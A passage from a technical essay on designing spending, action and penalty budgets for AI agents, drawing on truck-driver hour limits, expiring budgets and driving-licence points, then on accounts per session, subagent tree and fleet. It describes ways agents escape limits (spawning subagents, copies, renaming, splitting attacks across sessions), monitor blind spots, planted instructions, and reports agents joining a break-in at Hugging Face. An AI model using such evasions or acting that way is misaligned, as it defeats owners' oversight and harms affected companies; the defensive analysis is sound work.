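The system also has to notify someone as soon as the latch is set, and that person has to be available. Wu and colleagues warn that without staff to respond, a system that stops and calls for help becomes unavailable. If false alarms occur twice a week and each takes four hours to clear, the agent's work is blocked for eight hours a week. A latch that blocks only the affected supplier makes this delay less disruptive.

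### The 34-hour restart for truck drivers

Allowances can refill automatically, but what triggers the refill still matters. US truck drivers may not drive after 60 hours on duty in a rolling seven-day window or 70 hours in a rolling eight-day window, depending on their employer's schedule. Since 2003, drivers have been able to reset the count to zero by taking at least 34 consecutive hours off.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a driver who worked 72 hours from one Friday to the next, which is over the 70-hour limit. But the driver had the weekend off, which reset the count to zero on Monday, so only 60 of those hours counted.

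The restart also raises the maximum hours a driver can work per week. A driver may be on duty for 14 hours and must then rest for 10, so five shifts use up the 70 hours by hour 110. The 34-hour rest brings the cycle to 144 hours, or six days. Seventy hours every six days is almost 82 hours a week. According to the law firm Littler, the regulator was concerned about this increase from the maximum of 70 before the restart existed.

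The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), therefore allowed only one restart every 168 hours from July 2013, which brought the weekly maximum back to 70 hours. The rest also had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m. Congress suspended both conditions in December 2014 and ordered a study of their effects.

FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study Report to Congress* (2017) covers 235 drivers and 3,287 restarts. Drivers who took restarts less than 168 hours apart had 0.36 safety-critical events, such as hard braking or swerving, per 100 hours of driving, compared with 0.37 for those who waited at least 168 hours. The drivers who waited longer also averaged slightly more lapses on a reaction test during working periods (3.09 against 2.94), the opposite of what one would expect if the stricter rule helped. FMCSA concluded that the study had not shown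 a greater net benefit from the 2013 conditions. The trade magazine FleetOwner reported that the earlier rule then returned to full force. Overdrive's *FMCSA puts final nail in the coffin for restart regs* reports that drivers can again restart as often as they like.

This is weak evidence that unlimited resets are safe. The study didn't assign drivers to schedules at random, and all of them used restarts, so it couldn't show how restarts compare with a plain rolling limit. On average, the drivers worked about 10 hours per 24 hours of duty time, well below the 14-hour days needed to reach 82 hours a week. An earlier study of 106 drivers found more fatigue after restarts with only one night of rest, though GAO criticised FMCSA for possibly overstating what that study showed about crashes.

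The study gives clearer support to the idea behind the reset, which is that time off gives a tired driver a chance to recover from the fatigue the limit exists to prevent. FMCSA's summary of the results, *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017), reports that drivers slept about 6.5 hours a day during working periods and 8.6 hours during restarts.

An idle agent doesn't recover from anything. Suppose it may change 100 records in any seven days, but the count returns to zero after 34 idle hours. If the agent makes 100 changes in an hour and then waits, it can repeat this every 35 hours, for an average of 480 changes a week. The pause would be useful only if staff checked the changes during it, so the reset should depend on the completed check, because 34 hours can pass over a long weekend when nobody is working.

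### Budgets that expire

A reset on a fixed date also affects how people use what is left of a budget. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studied purchases by the US federal government, where unspent money generally expires at the end of the financial year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and information technology projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings.

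A rush alone wouldn't prove waste, because some purchases may take most of a year to prepare. The lower ratings make waste more likely, as does a comparison in the working-paper version by Liebman and Mahoney (2013). One federal agency could carry unused technology funds into the next year, and its technology spending neither surged nor fell in quality at the end of the year. This is only one agency, and it may differ from the others in other ways. Liebman and Mahoney also used a model of spending to estimate that carry-over could bring gains of up to 13 per cent, and that intermediate policies could achieve much of this.

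Agents don't necessarily behave like these officials. In the search experiment described earlier, a larger budget barely changed the number of searches, which suggests the agents weren't trying to use up what was left. The people who run agents may try to. An employee with half a weekly allowance left on the last evening has a reason to start a large task of doubtful value, because the unused half expires by the next morning. An agent told to make full use of its budget could do the same.

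### Carry-over, capped carry-over and full reset

An owner can avoid such a rush by letting the unused allowance carry over. If A is the allowance for each period and u the unused part of the last one, a full reset gives the agent A, full carry-over gives A + u, and carry-over with a cap K gives A + min(u, K). The table compares the three rules for a budget of 500 dollars a month and a cap of 250:

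| Rule | Available after a month with $200 unused | Available after five idle months | Reason to spend leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | $500 | $500 | Every unspent dollar expires |
| Capped carry-over | $700 | $750 | Only the amount above $250 expires |
| Full carry-over | $700 | $3,000 | None |

All three rules limit total spending over n months to 500 × n dollars, but they differ in how much an agent can spend at once. If a thief steals the agent's key after five idle months, the thief can spend up to 3,000 dollars under full carry-over and 750 dollars under capped carry-over. The capped rule works like a token bucket that holds at most 750 dollars and receives 500 at the start of each month.

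Capped carry-over is a reasonable default for model costs and ordinary purchases, where a rushed purchase wastes money and a moderate burst does little damage. A full reset is better for actions such as changing customer records, because the limit reflects how many errors the company can tolerate at one time, and a quiet month doesn't raise that number. The owner loses little by giving up carry-over here, as long as nobody has a reason to change records just to use up the allowance.

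Overspending should carry over under all three rules. If late charges bring a month's total to 530 dollars on a 500-dollar budget, a full reset cancels the extra 30. An agent that overspent by 30 dollars every month would then exceed its budget by 360 dollars a year. If the owner deducts the excess instead, the next month starts with 470 dollars.

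## Penalty points on driving licences as a precedent

Many countries keep a running count of each driver's traffic offences and withdraw the licence when the count reaches a limit. Millions of people have driven under these systems, so researchers have measured effects that nobody has yet measured for agents. Britain, Germany and France each have a different rule for how the count falls.

The table shows the main rules. The British rules come from the government guide *Penalty points (endorsements)*, and the German rules come from the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal website Verkehrslexikon. Most of the French rules come from the highway code, as reproduced with commentary by the building-trade safety site Prévention BTP on pages such as *Article L223-1 du Code de la route*. In all three countries, the account holder is the individual driver.

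| Part of the budget | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Points added for offences | Points added for offences | Points lost from a stock |
| Charge per offence | 1 to 11 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Limit | 12 | 8 | 12, the full stock |
| New drivers | Limit of 6 for two years | Separate probation rules | Stock of 6, which grows to 12 over three years without an offence |
| How the count falls | Offences more than three years apart don't add up | Each entry expires after 2.5, 5 or 10 years | Full stock returns after two or three years without an offence |
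| Clearance | A court can waive or shorten the ban | A seminar removes 1 point, once in five years | A course restores 4 points, once a year |

### Britain: a rolling total

A British driver gets 3 to 6 points for speeding, 3 for running a red light and 6 to 8 for driving without insurance. Suppose a driver gets 3 points each for speeding in January 2024, January 2025 and June 2026. A fourth 3-point offence in December 2026 would bring the total to 12. If the fourth offence came in February 2027 instead, the total would be 9, because the first offence would be more than three years old.

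Britain keeps offences on a driver's record after they have stopped adding to the points total. An entry for drink-driving, for example, stays valid for ten years, and a court can take it into account if the driver offends again in that time.

At 12 points the court must normally ban the driver. *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, Section 35* (1988) sets a minimum ban of six months. The minimum rises to one year if the driver received another ban of at least 56 days in the three years before the latest offence, and to two years if the driver received more than one. Points from before such a ban no longer count towards the next total, but the ban itself can make the next one longer.

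A court may spare a driver the ban, but not because the offences were minor, because of hardship that isn't exceptional, or because of circumstances that a court has already accepted in the past three years. A driver who avoids the ban keeps the points. A similar rule against reusing an excuse could apply when an owner clears an agent's alarm, so that staff couldn't approve the same explanation every month.

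### Germany: graver offences last longer

German law gives 1 point for ordinary safety offences, 2 for serious ones and for most traffic crimes, and 3 for crimes that lead to loss of the licence. These points expire after 2.5, 5 and 10 years respectively. Multiplied by their duration, they amount to 2.5, 10 and 30 point-years, a ratio of 1 to 4 to 12, compared with 1 to 2 to 3 for the points alone.

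Before a reform in 2014, a new offence could delay the expiry of older entries. A brochure from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the German federal office that keeps the register, explains that each entry now expires on its own date after a fixed period. A driver can therefore work out when a point will expire, and a minor offence no longer prolongs the entry for a serious one.

Courts can take months to decide a case, so the authorities use the total on the day of the latest offence, even if some points have since expired. Otherwise a driver could keep appealing against a new penalty until the old points had gone. The register therefore keeps expired entries for another year. An agent's budget needs the same rule when evidence arrives late. If an auditor discovers in March that an agent made a forbidden payment in January, the program should add the points for that payment to those that counted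 in January.

The authorities must write to the driver at 4 points and again at 6, and they withdraw the licence at 8. They can't skip a step, so a driver who reaches 8 points before the first letter goes out gets that letter, and the total drops to 5. After a withdrawal, the driver must wait at least six months for a new licence and normally needs an expert assessment.

### France: a stock that refills

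A French driver's stock of points falls with each offence, and the licence becomes invalid at zero. According to Prévention BTP, offences committed at the same time can remove at most 8 points in total. According to its *Article L223-6 du Code de la route*, a driver regains the full stock after two years without a new offence, or three if one of the offences was more serious, and a driver who loses a single point regains it after six months without another offence.

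In France, a new offence restarts the wait for lost points to return. If a driver who has lost 9 points goes 23 months without an offence and then loses 1 more, the 9 points are again at least two years from returning. In Britain or Germany, the older points would still expire on schedule. The French rule gives drivers the strongest reason to be careful just before their points return, but a driver who commits one minor offence every 23 months never gets all the points back by waiting.

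Drivers can recover points faster by taking a course. Each course restores 4 points, up to the maximum of 12, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Drivers have been able to take a course every year since a law of March 2011, which the deputy Jean-Pierre Grand raised with the interior minister in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 119257*. Taken every year, the course works like the refill of a token bucket that holds 12 points and gains 4 a year. A driver who takes it every year and loses 4 points a year could go on indefinitely, losing 40 points in ten years without reaching zero.

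### How large the effect is and how fast it fades

In *Driving licenses based on points systems* (2012), José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño combined the results of studies from around the world. They found that accidents, injuries and deaths fell by 15 to 20 per cent after a country introduced penalty points, but that the effect wore off in under eighteen months.

The timing of the effect helps to explain how points work. Removing dangerous drivers should have little effect at first and more later, because drivers need time to collect enough points to lose their licences. An effect that is largest at the start and then fades looks more like deterrence, since drivers may at first overestimate the chance of being caught and then learn the real one. But a new points system usually comes with publicity, and sometimes with extra policing, which may cause some of the early drop.

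*The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences* (Maria De Paola, Vincenzo Scoppa and Mariatiziana Falcone, 2013) estimates that the points system Italy introduced in July 2003 cut accidents by about 9 per cent and deaths by about 30 per cent. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in the figures at the date when the rule began. The design deals well with slow trends such as safer cars, which don't jump on one date, but it can't separate the effect of the points from that of a publicity campaign that began at the same time. It also measures the effect near the starting date, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

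In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Georges Dionne, Jean Pinquet and colleagues (2011) tested whether individual drivers become more careful as they accumulate points. Comparing drivers with many points to drivers with few is misleading, because those with many are on average worse drivers and so commit more offences even if each of them has become more careful. Dionne and colleagues therefore used Quebec records that follow drivers over time to separate the effect of the points from differences between drivers. They found that drivers became more careful as they came closer to losing their licences. A 1992 reform that tied insurance premiums to points also reduced offences by 15 per cent.

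An agent that doesn't care about its licence won't become more careful as its points build up, but the points are still evidence that it is riskier than others.

### Why points should be redeemable

*Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Jean-Marc Bourgeon and Pierre Picard, 2007) analyses such systems in a model where normal drivers respond to penalties and reckless drivers don't. The system has to keep normal drivers careful and take reckless drivers off the road. Giving points back for good driving rewards normal drivers for care and keeps them from losing their licences through occasional lapses over many years.

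A calculation shows the size of the second benefit. Suppose that each offence adds 3 points, the limit is 12, and offences come at random. The police catch a careful driver once every ten years on average and a reckless one twice a year. If points never expired, the careful driver would have a 57 per cent chance of losing the licence within 40 years. With a three-year window, that chance is below 1.5 per cent, while the reckless driver has an 85 per cent chance of reaching the limit within the first three years. Expiry rarely spares the reckless driver here because the police catch the two drivers at such different rates. If they caught the reckless driver only once every two years, the chance of reaching the limit within three years would fall to about 7 per cent.

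The reward has no obvious value for an agent, but the sorting does. An agent that works for years will collect some points through ordinary mistakes, and if points never expired, every long-serving agent would eventually be removed. It is reasonable for points from such mistakes to expire, but not points from signs of an attack, such as a forged approval.

### Deterrence and retraining

Points can make roads safer in four ways: they deter drivers, remove repeat offenders, indicate who is risky, and send some drivers for retraining.

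Deterrence works only on someone who expects to lose something. A language model's weights don't change because its account has reached 9 points, and the total may not be in its prompt. If the total is there, the model may act more cautiously, but the experiment in which agents made about as many searches with 100 calls as with 30 is a reason not to count on that. Training that punished high totals could produce caution, but it could also teach the agent to avoid detection.

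A limit can still deter the people behind the agent. A supplier that loses a contract when its agent reaches the limit has a reason to fix the agent, and so does a department whose agent stops working. This works only if the account belongs to someone who can change the agent and who bears the loss when it is interrupted.

It is hard to check whether retraining has changed a driver's behaviour. German law ordered an evaluation of whether the seminar improves behaviour, but drivers get the credit for a certificate of attendance alone. An agent's owner can do better by changing the instructions, the tool or the model and then rerunning the case that led to the points, along with new variations of it. If the agent passes, its points should be removed. Adding a reminder to the prompt is closer to a certificate of attendance, because the reminder has no effect on later sessions that don't include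 it.

### Removal and signalling

A ban can be more effective on an agent than on a driver. Britain has a separate offence of driving while disqualified, because a ban doesn't physically stop anyone from driving. A program can stop an agent by cancelling its access keys, as long as the agent has no other way to act.

Few drivers reach the limit. According to a government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the authorities withdrew 4,438 licences in 2008 under the old 18-point system, while about 2.3 million people had a single point on 1 January 2009. So few withdrawals may mean that the warnings work, or that the police catch few offences. In either case, removing so few drivers could account for only a small part of a 15 per cent fall in accidents, unless they were extraordinarily dangerous.

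Removing a faulty agent from service is harder when it runs as many copies. Suppose a company runs fifty copies of an agent, and each has 3 points for the same kind of error. None is near a limit of 12, so every copy keeps working, although their shared design has led to 150 points in total. Suspending one copy would also do little, since another with the same fault could take over its work. The company needs to total the points for the shared version and be able to suspend all fifty copies.

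Points are a useful signal only relative to the amount of work done. If version A makes 50 errors in a million actions and version B makes 5 in 10,000, B has made a tenth as many errors but its error rate is ten times higher. Licence points are not adjusted for the amount of driving, so a courier who drives all day has the same limit as someone who drives once a week. An owner should use the total to cap the damage and the rate to decide which version to replace.

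### Offences and permitted actions

Drivers get licence points after the police detect an offence and the driver admits it or an authority confirms it. If speed cameras catch one speeding trip in 500, a driver is caught for the fourth time after 2,000 such trips on average. An agent's budget also counts permitted actions, so it can be used up without an offence.

This also means that licence points are a precedent for only part of an agent's budget. They resemble the separate total for evidence of trouble. Drivers receive no points for driving 100,000 kilometres lawfully in a year, though limits on truck drivers' hours do restrict that kind of use.

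Penalising only detected offences gives offenders a reason to hide them. Britain gives 6 points to a person who fails to say who was driving, the same as for the most serious speeding offence, so a driver caught speeding can't reduce their points by staying silent. Likewise, a gap in an agent's log should use up at least as much of its budget as the worst action the gap could conceal.

### Points passed to other people

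Some drivers avoid points by having someone else take them. Richard Damm, who heads the office that keeps the German register, told a parliamentary hearing that German law had until then not banned this, or the business of finding people willing to do it (Damm 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*). In its bill, published by the Bundestag, the government argued that public offers of this kind undermine the points system. The law now forbids people to deceive the authorities about who committed an offence that carries points, and to offer or arrange the deception. Denner (2026), in *Points trading banned*, reports that the change takes effect on 1 July 2026, with fines of up to 30,000 euros for commercial traders.

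Agents could pass on charges without lying or paying anyone. A purchasing agent near its limit can hand an order to another agent with no charges on its account. A ban would be hard to apply, because delegating work like this may be part of the agent's normal job. It is easier to record which agent gave the instruction and charge that agent as well.

Penalty points are harder to apply to agents than to drivers because an agent can be renamed or updated. Germany deletes a driver's old points when it issues a new licence after a withdrawal, but this is safe only because the register recognises the person and the law imposes a wait and usually an assessment. An agent can get a new name within a minute, and if an update cleared its record, the owner could remove 9 points by changing one word of the instructions. But the owner would gain nothing from a real repair if the record always survived.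 A sensible compromise is to carry the points over to the new version and delete them only when it passes a test on the errors that caused them.

### What to copy

The lower limit for new drivers is worth copying. A new agent could start with half the usual limit, since nobody yet knows how often it fails. France raises a new driver's stock of points after each year without an offence, but an agent could spend that year idle. The owner should therefore raise the agent's limit after a set number of checked actions. A major update would put the agent back on the lower limit.

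Staged responses are also useful if the warning goes to a person who can act on it. The German rule that lowers the count when a letter is late is fair to drivers, who can't respond to a warning they never received. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent, because an agent can earn 8 points in a minute, and the rule would then return it to 5 and let it continue. An agent should be stopped at the final limit whether or not anyone has read the earlier warnings.

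An agent's budget should also omit the French cap on points for offences committed together. The cap protects a driver from losing a whole licence in a single incident, but an attacker could use it to commit ten violations at once and receive the penalty for two.

An agent's owner can copy the rules that keep points on a licence longer for more serious offences, require tests before a driver gets a licence back, and, in Britain, make each new ban longer than the last. The owner should also limit how often an agent can earn points back, even when every repair is real, because an agent that needs the same repair every month has a fault that the repairs aren't fixing.

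## Whose budget it is: session, user, agent identity or the whole tree

Licence points work because a register ties them to one person, but an agent's charges have no such obvious owner. When a support agent pays a refund, the company could add it to the total for the session, the task, the user, the agent, the agent's tree or the whole company. A limit of 100 refunds a day means something different in each case.

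### Six account holders

| Account holder | What the total catches | How charges escape it | Whom it can wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Harm that builds up over the steps of one run | A new session starts from zero | Someone doing a long, legitimate job in one session |
| Task | Work spread over several sessions or agents | Someone divides the job into several tasks | A team with one unusually large task |
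| User | Repeated sessions, and several agents working for one person | A second login, or an agent that runs on a schedule without a user | The user's other agents |
| Agent identity | A faulty or hijacked agent, whoever it works for | Copies, new names, and subagents with their own accounts | Other customers of the same agent |
| Agent tree | Work that an agent passes to its subagents | A request to an agent outside the tree | Subagents whose sibling has used up the total |
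| Organisation | Everything the company's agents do together | Work by other companies' agents | Everyone, after one agent's fault |

A charge can count towards several of these accounts at once. The design by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company, and allows an order only if it fits within all three.

A budget for the agent alone works badly when the agent serves many people. If a support agent may pay 500 refunds a day and one dishonest customer obtains all 500, every other customer has to wait until the next day. If each customer also has a limit of three, the dishonest one gets three refunds and the rest can still get theirs. Web servers raised the same problem because one program works for thousands of visitors. In 1999 Banga, Druschel and Mogul proposed resource containers, which let the operating system charge each piece of work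 to the visitor who caused it instead of to the program.

A budget tracked only per user can penalize the user for an attack on one of their agents. If a planted instruction makes a user's research agent send 100 emails and use up their allowance, their calendar agent can't send an invitation. A lower limit for each agent within the user's total would leave the calendar agent some of the allowance.

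### Within one session

*NEXUS* (2026) is a safety monitor for agents that use tools. Its designers tested it on 120 sessions they had written, 95 of which contained an unsafe step that depended on earlier ones. When the monitor checked each step separately, it caught none of the 95. When the designers added four running records for the session (the data the agent had seen, the permissions it had collected, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost), the monitor caught all 95 and stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions.

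This shows that the missing record caused the failures, but the designers wrote both the sessions and the rules, so real sessions would probably be harder. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

A session account also loses its total when the session ends. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that split a malicious instruction across more than 50 sessions, with one harmless-looking fragment in each.

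### Harm assembled across runs

Wu and colleagues worked out when a monitor that sees one run at a time must fail. Suppose an attacker splits a forbidden action across several runs, and everything the monitor receives is exactly as likely in an attack as in honest work. Because its alarms depend only on what it receives, even a more capable monitor would raise them equally often in both cases. To catch 90 per cent of the attacks, it would have to raise an alarm in 90 per cent of the honest series of runs too.

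The condition is demanding because it covers the whole sequence of inputs, including old notes that the agent reads back from memory. If the last run loads all the earlier fragments, even a monitor that restarts each time may see them together. Restarting alone therefore doesn't make an attack undetectable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When the condition does hold, storing the old inputs wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both cases. The monitor would need other evidence, such as the date of an approval or a record that someone had already rejected the request.

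Budgets usually deal with an easier case, in which each run looks ordinary but a total kept across the runs doesn't.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of keeping safety records from one run to the next. They used five types of attack, each in 200 series of ten tasks. One type reused an old approval, and another repeated a job the agent had already completed. In four of the five, a defence could recognise the violation only from records of earlier runs. The attacks succeeded in 88.4 to 97.6 per cent of series against the five baselines, which ranged from no defence to an audit after the last task. Against LoopHarness, which keeps its records throughout the series, they succeeded in 0.1 per cent, or one series in 1,000. LoopHarness completed 96.9 per cent of the target tasks in series without an attack, about the same as the undefended agent's 97.4 per cent.

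The best baseline is less impressive than its 88.4 per cent suggests. Its reviewer read only the agent's final answer, and the baseline completed just 87.8 per cent of the honest target tasks, so it mostly stopped both honest and malicious work.

The gap between LoopHarness and the baselines doesn't predict how much LoopHarness would reduce real attacks. Wu and colleagues designed each type of attack to break a rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces, and when they removed that part, the matching attack succeeded in at least 96 per cent of series. They also ran the test only once, with one choice of models. The gap does show that these defences needed the missing records. Wu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work, although a new subagent also starts fresh.

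### From one agent to 156

Suppose an agent may make 100 calls and start five subagents, each with a fresh allowance of 100 calls and the same right to start five more. Three levels down, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, which can make 15,600 calls. In general, if each agent may make A calls and start b subagents, a tree that goes d levels down can make

A × (1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ)

calls. With five levels instead of three, the same rules allow 390,600.

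Trees of this shape are possible with common settings. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, allows three levels and five subagents at a time by default. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can also start subagents, with the same default limit of three levels. Claude Code allows three levels and 20 subagents at once, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but the limit of 20 doesn't block subagents that the user forks or resumes.

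A limit on how many subagents run at the same time doesn't limit how many run in total. If a finished subagent frees its place, an agent limited to 100 calls could use them all to start subagents. If those subagents and their own subagents did the same, there would be just over a million agents.

Unix has a similar gap. Its limit on processor time applies to a single process, or running program. When that process starts another, the new one inherits the limit but its count begins at zero. A separate limit on the number of processes each user can have stops a program that endlessly copies itself.

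Requiring that no subagent has a higher limit than its parent isn't enough either, because all 156 agents in the example meet that condition. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lets limits fall but not rise along the chain of delegation, but it also keeps a record of earlier actions for the whole session.

### Splitting the parent's budget

One remedy is to take each subagent's budget out of its parent's. *Agent Contracts* requires that the subagents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. The parent can divide its budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each subtask, or by negotiation, and it keeps 10 to 15 per cent in reserve. Unused amounts return to a common pool.

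For the total to hold, the parent's budget must cover its own use plus its children's budgets. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves from the bottom of the tree upwards that this rule is sufficient. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If every child's branch stays within that child's budget, the use of the parent and all its branches is at most the parent's use plus the children's budgets, which the rule keeps within the parent's budget. The same step applies at each level up to the root.

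If the rule left out the parent's own use, a root agent with 100 calls could give 20 to each of five children and still make 100 itself. Each further level could do the same, so three levels of subagents would allow 400 calls in total.

*Agent Contracts* reports a test with 50 research topics, in which three agents worked one after another. The allocated budgets never exceeded the total, as expected, because the program checks the sum when it allocates them. But one agent used 56,000 tokens before the program stopped it, though its allowance was 40,000.

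Small errors in budget transfers between agents can create budget from nothing. In an early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, a parent could give a subagent a negative amount, which increased the parent's allowance. The developers fixed this in the next version.

When a subagent retires, only the unused part of its budget should return to the parent agent. If the used part returned too, the parent could lend the same 100 calls ten times. In *L3M* (2026), a system that lends budget to subagents, a loan returns when the subagent retires. The proof of its limit covers one batch of loans at a time, so it doesn't bound the total when a parent lends to one batch after another.

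Taking back a subagent's budget can go wrong if the subagent only seems to have stopped. If a parent takes back 100 calls because a subagent hasn't answered, and the subagent then finishes its work, both can use the same 100 calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the rule for dividing a parent's budget doesn't prevent this.

Splitting also becomes impractical in a deep tree. If 156 agents share 600 calls equally, each gets fewer than four.

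### A shared pool, or a charge to every ancestor

Another remedy is a single budget for the whole tree. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that controls how much company data an agent can retrieve. It counts distinct facts, and the main agent and all its subagents share one total for the approved task, so starting more subagents doesn't release more data.

*FactGate* shares only some of its limits across the task tree, however. Each task also has its own limit, 128 requests by default, and a refused request counts only towards that limit. A refusal can reveal something about the data, so a tree of 156 tasks could collect up to 19,968 small clues from refusals. Whoever approves new subtasks therefore also decides how many clues the tree can collect. A new main task gets a fresh budget for facts too.

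The remaining option is to count every action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and all of its ancestors. *Agent libOS* does this, so a call by an agent three levels below the root counts against four budgets, and any one of them blocks the call if it is used up.

The three remedies differ most when some subtasks need many more calls than others. Suppose a job may use 600 calls, and the parent agent needs 50 and starts five subagents. Splitting gives each of the six agents 100 calls. The pool lets them share all 600. Under the ancestor rule, each subagent may use up to 200, as long as the whole tree stays within 600.

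| Remedy | One subtask needs 180 calls, the others 20 each | One subagent loops, the others need 80 calls each |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The program stops the difficult subtask at 100 calls | The loop stops at 100 calls, and the others finish |
| Shared pool | Everything finishes | The loop may use up the pool before the others finish |
| Charging every ancestor | Everything finishes | The loop stops at 200 calls, and the others finish |

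Charging every ancestor does best here because the subagents' limits add up to 1,000, more than the parent's 600. This gives a difficult subtask room, but three looping subagents could use up the whole job's budget. Of the three methods, only splitting guarantees each subagent its share.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by agents, combines two of the remedies. A subagent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment also counts against the parent. A person must sign a certificate for every subagent, which prevents an agent from creating subagents on its own. In the example above, that person would have to sign 155 certificates.

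Delegation doesn't always form a tree, because two agents may give work to the same third agent, which then has two parents. If the program charged each path separately, it would charge any common ancestor twice for one call. It should instead list all the accounts above the call and charge each one once.

### Delegating work without the right to act

The 156 agents matter less if most of them can't do damage. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, distinguishes the tree of agents that work in a sealed environment from the smaller tree of agents with authority to act outside it. A subagent that drafts a software fix in a disposable copy uses computing time but no risk allowance. The system deducts from the allowance only when it gives a subagent access to the live service.

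Suppose each agent with authority starts five subagents on average, and one in ten of those receives authority. Each agent with authority then passes it to 0.5 subagents on average, so the expected number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If one in four receives authority, the average rises to 1.25, and without a depth limit the chain may never end. Wang shows that in the second case, making each agent safer can't reduce the risk for the whole tree to zero. Each agent with authority starts five subagents on average in both cases, so it can be reasonable to let agents start many subagents while giving authority to few.

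Under Wang's risk budget, the system sets an upper bound on the chance of serious harm before each approval and deducts it from a fixed allowance. If the allowance is 5 per cent, the chance of any such harm in the whole tree is at most 5 per cent, even if the agents' failures are linked.

This holds only if each bound is right for the subagent that gets approval. Suppose half of the subagents carry no risk and half carry a 2 per cent risk, so the average is 1 per cent. If the parent asks for authority only for the difficult cases, and these are the risky half, the system deducts 1 per cent for each when it should deduct 2. Wang tested the design on mathematical models and simulated data, not on working agents.

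### Fleets of 200 and 1,000 agents

A company may also run many agents that no common parent started, like the fifty purchasing agents that together exceeded the company's loss tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler repeated that simulation with other fleet sizes, keeping the tolerance at 250,000 dollars. When the only limits were on single orders and on each agent's rate, ten agents stayed within the tolerance. Losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or 12 million dollars, with 1,000.

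These figures all come to about 12,000 dollars per agent, so losses grow in proportion to the fleet. At that rate, the average loss would exceed the tolerance at about 21 agents. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses than one with fifty, and if the tolerance grew with the fleet, the ratio of average loss to tolerance would stay near 2.4. The result is a warning for companies that add agents without reconsidering their limits.

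With one account for the company, losses stayed at about 0.48 of the tolerance at every fleet size. But that account has room for only 32 orders of median value a day, so in a fleet of 1,000, at least 968 agents couldn't place one. Dividing the budget equally would be even worse, because each agent would get 250 dollars and a median order adds 7,800 dollars to the account. Even with fifty agents, each share would be 5,000 dollars, which is still too little for a median order.

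Accounts for each workflow are a better compromise. In another test, one workflow went out of control and used up the shared budget, which left the other with 48 per cent of its normal throughput. With a sub-budget set at 60 per cent of the company's limit, the other workflow reached 89 per cent, and the company's total limit still held. Two such sub-budgets would add up to 120 per cent of that limit, so the company would still need its own account.

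The case for these wider accounts depends on agents acting alike. The most direct evidence is the benchmark result in which a planted instruction led 84 per cent of the agents that met it to produce the same outside effect. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked at 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, each with at least three attempts. Attempts at the same task took the same kinds of outside action far more often than chance would explain. Such actions made up only 22 per cent of all tool calls and mostly came near the end of a run, so no agent looked unusual by itself. Agents agree on a benchmark task partly because they understood it, but the owner's exposure grows whatever the reason.

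Agents can also cooperate directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Copies, new names and shared keys

A per-agent budget depends on a reliable agent identity. If an owner copies an agent ten times and each copy gets its own account, the copies together can use ten times the original limit, even though nobody decided to raise it. *Agent libOS* avoids this when it starts a copy from a saved state by reserving the copy's budget against the current parent's account. It also removes any access rights that the owner has withdrawn since the state was saved.

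New names have the same effect as copies. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. He showed that a system can't reliably prevent such attacks without a trusted authority that vouches for identities. A company already has such an authority for its staff and can use it for agents too. The program that starts an agent should assign its identity, and the agent should not be able to change it. New identities could also share their owner's budget instead of getting their own, so that creating more of them wouldn't raise the total.

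If ten agents share one API key, the provider's total for that key is correct, but it doesn't show which agent caused a sudden rise, and blocking the key stops all ten. If one agent has three keys, it may get three limits. A company can give each agent its own key and add up usage by owner, so it can stop one agent and still track the total.

When an agent passes work to another company's agent, all these accounts record only the request and any payment for it. Only the other company can measure that work, and it should count it against the budget of the customer whose agent asked for it.

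## Charging before the action: reservations, races and overshoot

An account can exceed its limit even when it belongs to the right holder. The rule S + c ≤ L works only if S includes everything already under way and c is known before the action runs. But a model call has no final price until it ends, two subagents can read the same balance before either spends, and a loss may be discovered long after the order that caused it.

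### How a total passes its limit

In the *Agent Contracts* experiment with three research agents, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 even though the monitor was working. The monitor checks the total only between actions, so it can block the next call but not one already running. If it checked after every action, the last action alone must have used more than 16,000 tokens. With a limit of L tokens and n calls running at once, each using at most m tokens, the total can come close to L + n × m.

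Even when prices are known, a program can go wrong through a race, a fault that depends on the order in which its parts run. Suppose a company has 100 dollars left in its daily budget. One agent wants to buy stationery for 80 dollars and another wants to order catering for 60. If both read the balance before either records an order, both pass the check and the company goes 40 dollars over budget.

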